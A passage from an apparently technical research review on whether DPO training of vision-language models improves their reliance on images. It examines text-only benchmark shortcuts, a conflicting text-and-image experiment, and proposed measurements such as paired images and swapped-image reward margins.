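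Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark, with all the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It succeeded without learning anything about X-ray images because the training and test questions shared the same textual patterns.

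The wording of the prompt affects a model's score without the image. GPT-5.1 generally did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Blind tests that announce the missing image are commonly used to weed out questions that a model can answer from the text, so they may miss some of these questions.

They also propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. With three models, this removed about three quarters of each benchmark. Chance accounts for a good part of that, since three models guessing independently on a five-choice test would between them answer 49% of the questions correctly. The cleaned test is also biased toward questions whose text points to a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA even with the images, below the 20% expected from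 guessing.

The hallucination tests in the DPO literature seem less prone to this problem, judging by the chance-level results on POPE and the sharp drop on AMBER. But neither Lan and colleagues nor Asadi and colleagues tested MMHal-Bench, the only test with a no-image DPO result.

### A DPO-trained model with conflicting text and images

In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested more directly whether DPO changes a model's reliance on images. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a question, one passage as text and a different passage as an image. The passages supported different answers, and both contradicted the answer the model gave from memory.

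They counted the model as following a source only if all three of its sampled responses gave that source's answer. With $I$ as the rate of following the image and $T$ as the rate of following the text, they calculated

$$G = 100 \times \frac{I - T}{I + T}.$$

A value of 100 means that when the model followed either source, it always followed the image, and −100 means that it always followed the text.

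| Order of the sources | $G$ before DPO | $G$ after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Image, then text | −68.89 | −88.08 |
| Text, then image | 68.47 | 65.57 |

Before training, the model mostly followed whichever came last, the text or the image. After DPO, it relied more on the text in both orders, much more when the text came last but only slightly more when the image did. Averaged over the two orders, it followed the misleading image in 41.11% of cases before DPO and 38.15% after. The set has 135 question pairs, each tested in four arrangements, so the difference is about 16 of 540 cases.

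They report that rate only as an average, so it isn't clear whether the rate fell in both orders. The shift in $G$ doesn't settle this. Because $G$ is a ratio, it can move toward text when the model follows the image less often and goes back to its own memory, even if the model doesn't follow the text more often.

The result is also weak evidence about ordinary preference data, because the 1,834 training pairs trained the model to contradict the image. In each pair, the image showed a passage with a false answer, the rejected response repeated that answer, and the chosen response gave the true one. The model could have learned to disregard the image or simply to favor answers it had learned earlier, and it could have learned the latter without an image. Reading a passage in an image is also quite different from checking whether a man is standing in a kitchen.

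The experiment shows that DPO can alter the weight a model gives to an image without making its use of images more reliable. Supervised fine-tuning on similar examples, with some mismatched images and claims added, did better, moving $G$ toward zero in both orders (from −68.97 to −67.07 and from 73.82 to 52.04). It also made the model slightly more likely to follow correct images. Lee and colleagues don't report whether DPO had this effect.

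### Measurements that could separate the explanations

Three kinds of measurement could reveal a visual benefit that ordinary benchmark scores miss. Each would compare the base model, a model trained normally, and a model trained on the same pairs without images.

Each model takes the same question-answering test with and without images. A gain that appears equally in both conditions didn't come from better use of the images. A gain that disappears without images is weaker evidence that the model learned to use them better, because in the geometry experiments even gains learned without useful images almost vanished when the test images were removed. The model trained with useful images therefore has to be compared with the one trained without them. Open-ended descriptions are a poor test here, since a model can get a perfect hallucination score by naming nothing.

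**Paired images with opposite answers.** As in NaturalBench, a question such as "Is there a man in the kitchen?" goes with two photographs, $m_1$ where the answer is yes and $m_2$ where it is no. Accuracy on such pairs can rise without better vision. Suppose the log-odds of yes are 3 for the first photograph and 1 for the second, so that the model says yes to both. If training lowers the log-odds by 2 for every image, they become 1 and −1, and both answers are now right. The difference between the two photographs avoids this problem:

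$$D = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{yes} \mid m_1,q)}{\pi_\theta(\text{no} \mid m_1,q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{yes} \mid m_2,q)}{\pi_\theta(\text{no} \mid m_2,q)}.$$

$D$ is 2 before and after the change because a constant shift cancels. $D$ grows only if the model separates the two pictures more strongly.

Researchers compute the reward margin on held-out preference pairs twice, once with the correct image and once with a different one. Because the text stays the same, any difference between the two margins comes from the image. The most demanding version would swap in a similar scene where the rejected answer is true, which would show whether the preference reverses when it should.

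If normal training teaches a visual skill that benchmarks miss, these measures should show more dependence on the image after normal training than after no-image training. If they show the same dependence, the remaining explanations are predictable labels, a better answering style and sampling noise. Testing the no-image model on new preference pairs would show how well it can predict the labels from text. Comparing the models at equal coverage or with equal shares of yes answers would show how much of the gain comes from caution. Checking for sampling noise requires larger tests and repeated training runs.

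Lee has already made something close to the swapped-image measurement. Lee took the untrained model's captions of 500 photographs and recorded how much preference training changed the log-probability at the start of each object word. Multiplied by $\beta$, this change is roughly the implicit reward for that word. Lee then subtracted the average change for hallucinated objects from the average for real ones to measure how strongly training favoured the real ones, and repeated the calculation with each photograph replaced by one from another example.

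| Model | Preference for real objects, right image | Preference for real objects, wrong image |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 4.21 | 0.85 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| CSR | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| HA-DPO | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| POVID | 0.42 | 1.04 |

For four of the five models, the preference that training added was at least as strong with the wrong photograph as with the right one. These models must have learned it from the captions, perhaps from which objects are often hallucinated or where they tend to appear in a description. All of these models were trained with the right images, so having them evidently doesn't ensure that a model's new preferences depend on them.

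RLAIF-V is the exception. It lost about 80% of its preference when given the wrong photograph, and it kept the largest advantage when Lee matched coverage. Preference training can therefore produce preferences that depend heavily on the image. It is unknown whether RLAIF-V needed its training images to develop this dependence.
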